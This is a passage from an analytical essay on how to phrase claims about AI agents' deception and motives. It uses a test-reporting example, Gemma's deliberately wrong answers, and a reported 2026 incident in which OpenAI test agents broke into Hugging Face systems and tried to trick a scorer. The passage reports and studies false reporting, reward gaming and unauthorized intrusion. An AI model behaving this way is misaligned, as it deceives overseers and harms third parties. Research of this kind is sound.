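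Engineers have good reason to care which case it is, because a longer printout would prevent the mistake but wouldn't help with an agent that already had the full result. They can also test for the difference. Given a full printout, an agent that had only been mistaken should report the failure. If the agent is told that the user always reruns the tests, a deceptive one has less to gain from a false report, while one with a fixed habit will probably keep making them. Smith and colleagues suggest a similar test for a dog that whines to go out when it doesn't need to, which is to see whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

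The agent's other actions may also be evidence. If it reports that all tests pass and then goes back to work on the one that fails, this suggests it had registered the failure. Smith and colleagues therefore think agents that take real actions may provide clearer examples of deception than chatbots.

Even when a false answer looks deliberate, it can be hard to tell whether it is deceptive. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a user asks a multiple-choice question, claims that the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Researchers had planned to count a wrong answer as deceptive if the model could otherwise answer correctly. But Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone, since it immediately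 revealed what it was doing. They think it may have been trying to refuse while also obeying the demand for a letter, though they allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user and failed to keep quiet.

### Does the description hold in new conditions?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a problem for descriptions that merely fit what a system has done so far. He was commenting on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), which defends Dennett's approach to agency. In many arguments about AI risk, people predict that a system will do something new and harmful after its release, and explain this by saying that it has the wrong goal. Shah points out that if "it has this goal" means only that the goal reliably predicts the system's behaviour, we have checked this only in situations where nothing disastrous happened. We still need a reason to expect the predictions to hold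 elsewhere. He suggests looking for one in how the system works inside, in trends across many systems, or in what kinds of behaviour training tends to produce.

jbkjr replied that we can require the predictions to hold in new situations too. We would then need further assumptions about the system to explain why they should, but the intentional stance would still tell us what we mean by "agent". Shah agreed.

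Shah was criticising the intentional stance, but his point applies at least as much to plain behavioural reports. "The agent left the correct test alone in all forty runs" describes only those runs. We have some reason to expect the same if the next project is similar, but less if it has no file of tax rules. "The agent tends to leave correct tests alone" also covers new runs, but it doesn't explain why the tendency should continue. "It can tell an out-of-date test from faulty software" offers an explanation, which may be wrong. A writer who removes the mental words to be safe may therefore also remove the only part of the sentence that readers could use to predict what happens after release.

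*Making the “stance” explicit* proposes, as a compromise, that writers say which of Dennett's three stances they are taking. This may help them avoid mistakes such as assuming that a system wants rewards because developers rewarded it during training. Stating a stance takes very little effort, but it doesn't replace evidence, since an engineer can say they are talking about an agent's desires and still be wrong about them.

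### One sentence about motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At first, according to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents had done this to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated. Its statement about motive in August was, in substance:

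*The agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test was scored.*

The word "seemed" is about the strength of the evidence. Caution was warranted because noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. "Motivated by understanding" means that the agents wanted to understand the scoring, not that they already did. "Mainly" could mean either that most of the agents had this motive or that it was the strongest of each agent's several motives.

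We can try to restate the sentence in three ways. These restatements are examples of what such claims would look like, not findings from the investigation.

- **Outputs:** Most of the agents output more commands that would fetch the scoring program's code than commands that would fetch the answers.
- **Dispositions:** If the scoring program's code had been in their prompts, but not the answers, most of the agents would not have output the commands that led to the break-in.
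- **Inner causes:** Most of the agents were in an inner state that tends to occur when the scoring program's code is missing from the prompt, and to end when the code appears there. Without this state, they would not have output the commands that led to the break-in.

The table marks each paraphrase against the five conditions for a good paraphrase, adapted to a sentence about motive.

| Condition | Outputs | Dispositions | Inner causes |
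|---|---|---|---|
| Requires the same facts to be true | Met | Met | Met |
| Excludes a match by luck | Not met | Partly met | Mostly met |
| Respects how the agents represent the scoring | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Keeps the link with aims | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Supports the same expectations | Not met | Met for one case | Met where the state recurs |

The first condition is easy to meet here. An agent can want to understand the scoring without ever understanding it, so the original sentence requires only that the test had some method of scoring. All three paraphrases require that too.

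An agent that fetches every file it can find might happen to fetch more scoring code than answers. It would satisfy the paraphrase in outputs without having any interest in the scoring. The paraphrase in dispositions excludes this agent, because it would keep fetching files even with the code in its prompt. But that paraphrase would wrongly include an agent that stopped only because the extra code filled its prompt. Researchers who posit an inner state can look for whatever else switches it on and off, so they have a better chance of noticing such accidents.

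If the scoring program is also the largest file on the system, any command that fetches the scoring program fetches the largest file. But wanting to understand the scoring isn't the same as wanting to understand the largest file. Researchers could test which description fits by moving the scoring code to a small file and checking whether the disposition or the inner state follows the code. This would rule out one rival description, but there are always others.

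The last two paraphrases partly capture the aim, because they include the claim that the agents would stop once they had what they were missing. This is close to Ward's definition of intention. But neither presents the missing code as a *reason* for breaking in, and neither leads readers to ask why the agents wanted to understand the scoring. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, describes efforts to trick the scorer into accepting cheats (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). This suggests that understanding the scoring was a means to something else.

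Someone who accepts the original sentence will also expect the agents to look for scoring details in other tests, and to be satisfied with an explanation in English instead of code. The paraphrase in terms of outputs supports neither expectation. The one in terms of dispositions covers only the case where the code is in the prompt. The paraphrase in terms of inner causes gives a reason to expect similar behaviour wherever the same state occurs, which is the kind of reason Shah asked for. However, researchers would first have to find that state.

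Some of these differences would change what a developer does next. If the agents wanted the answers, the obvious response is to protect the answers better. If they wanted to understand the scoring, that might achieve little, and the developer might consider telling them how the scoring works. But if they wanted to understand the scorer in order to trick it, telling them could be a serious mistake, because it would give them what they needed. So before acting on METR's sentence, a developer needs to know the agents' further aim, which isn't in the sentence.

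The two meanings of "mainly" matter for a similar reason. If it means that most of the agents had a particular motive, a measure aimed at that motive would not affect the minority who had a different one. If it means that the motive was the strongest of several in every agent, removing it might still leave each of them with enough reason to break in.

Talk of motives also leads readers to ask where the motives came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" drove such misbehaviour, and how training and deployment produced them. A developer with only the list of outputs could block the commands in it, but would have less reason to look at what training had rewarded.

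Other differences matter much less. A developer deciding whether to put the scoring code in the next prompt doesn't need to settle whether the inner state deserves to be called a motive, or whether a lookup table could have the same dispositions. They can run the test with and without the code in the prompt and compare how often agents break in and how often they cheat. They could then decide from those results without using the word "motivated". Until they have the results, METR's sentence at least suggests which experiment to run.
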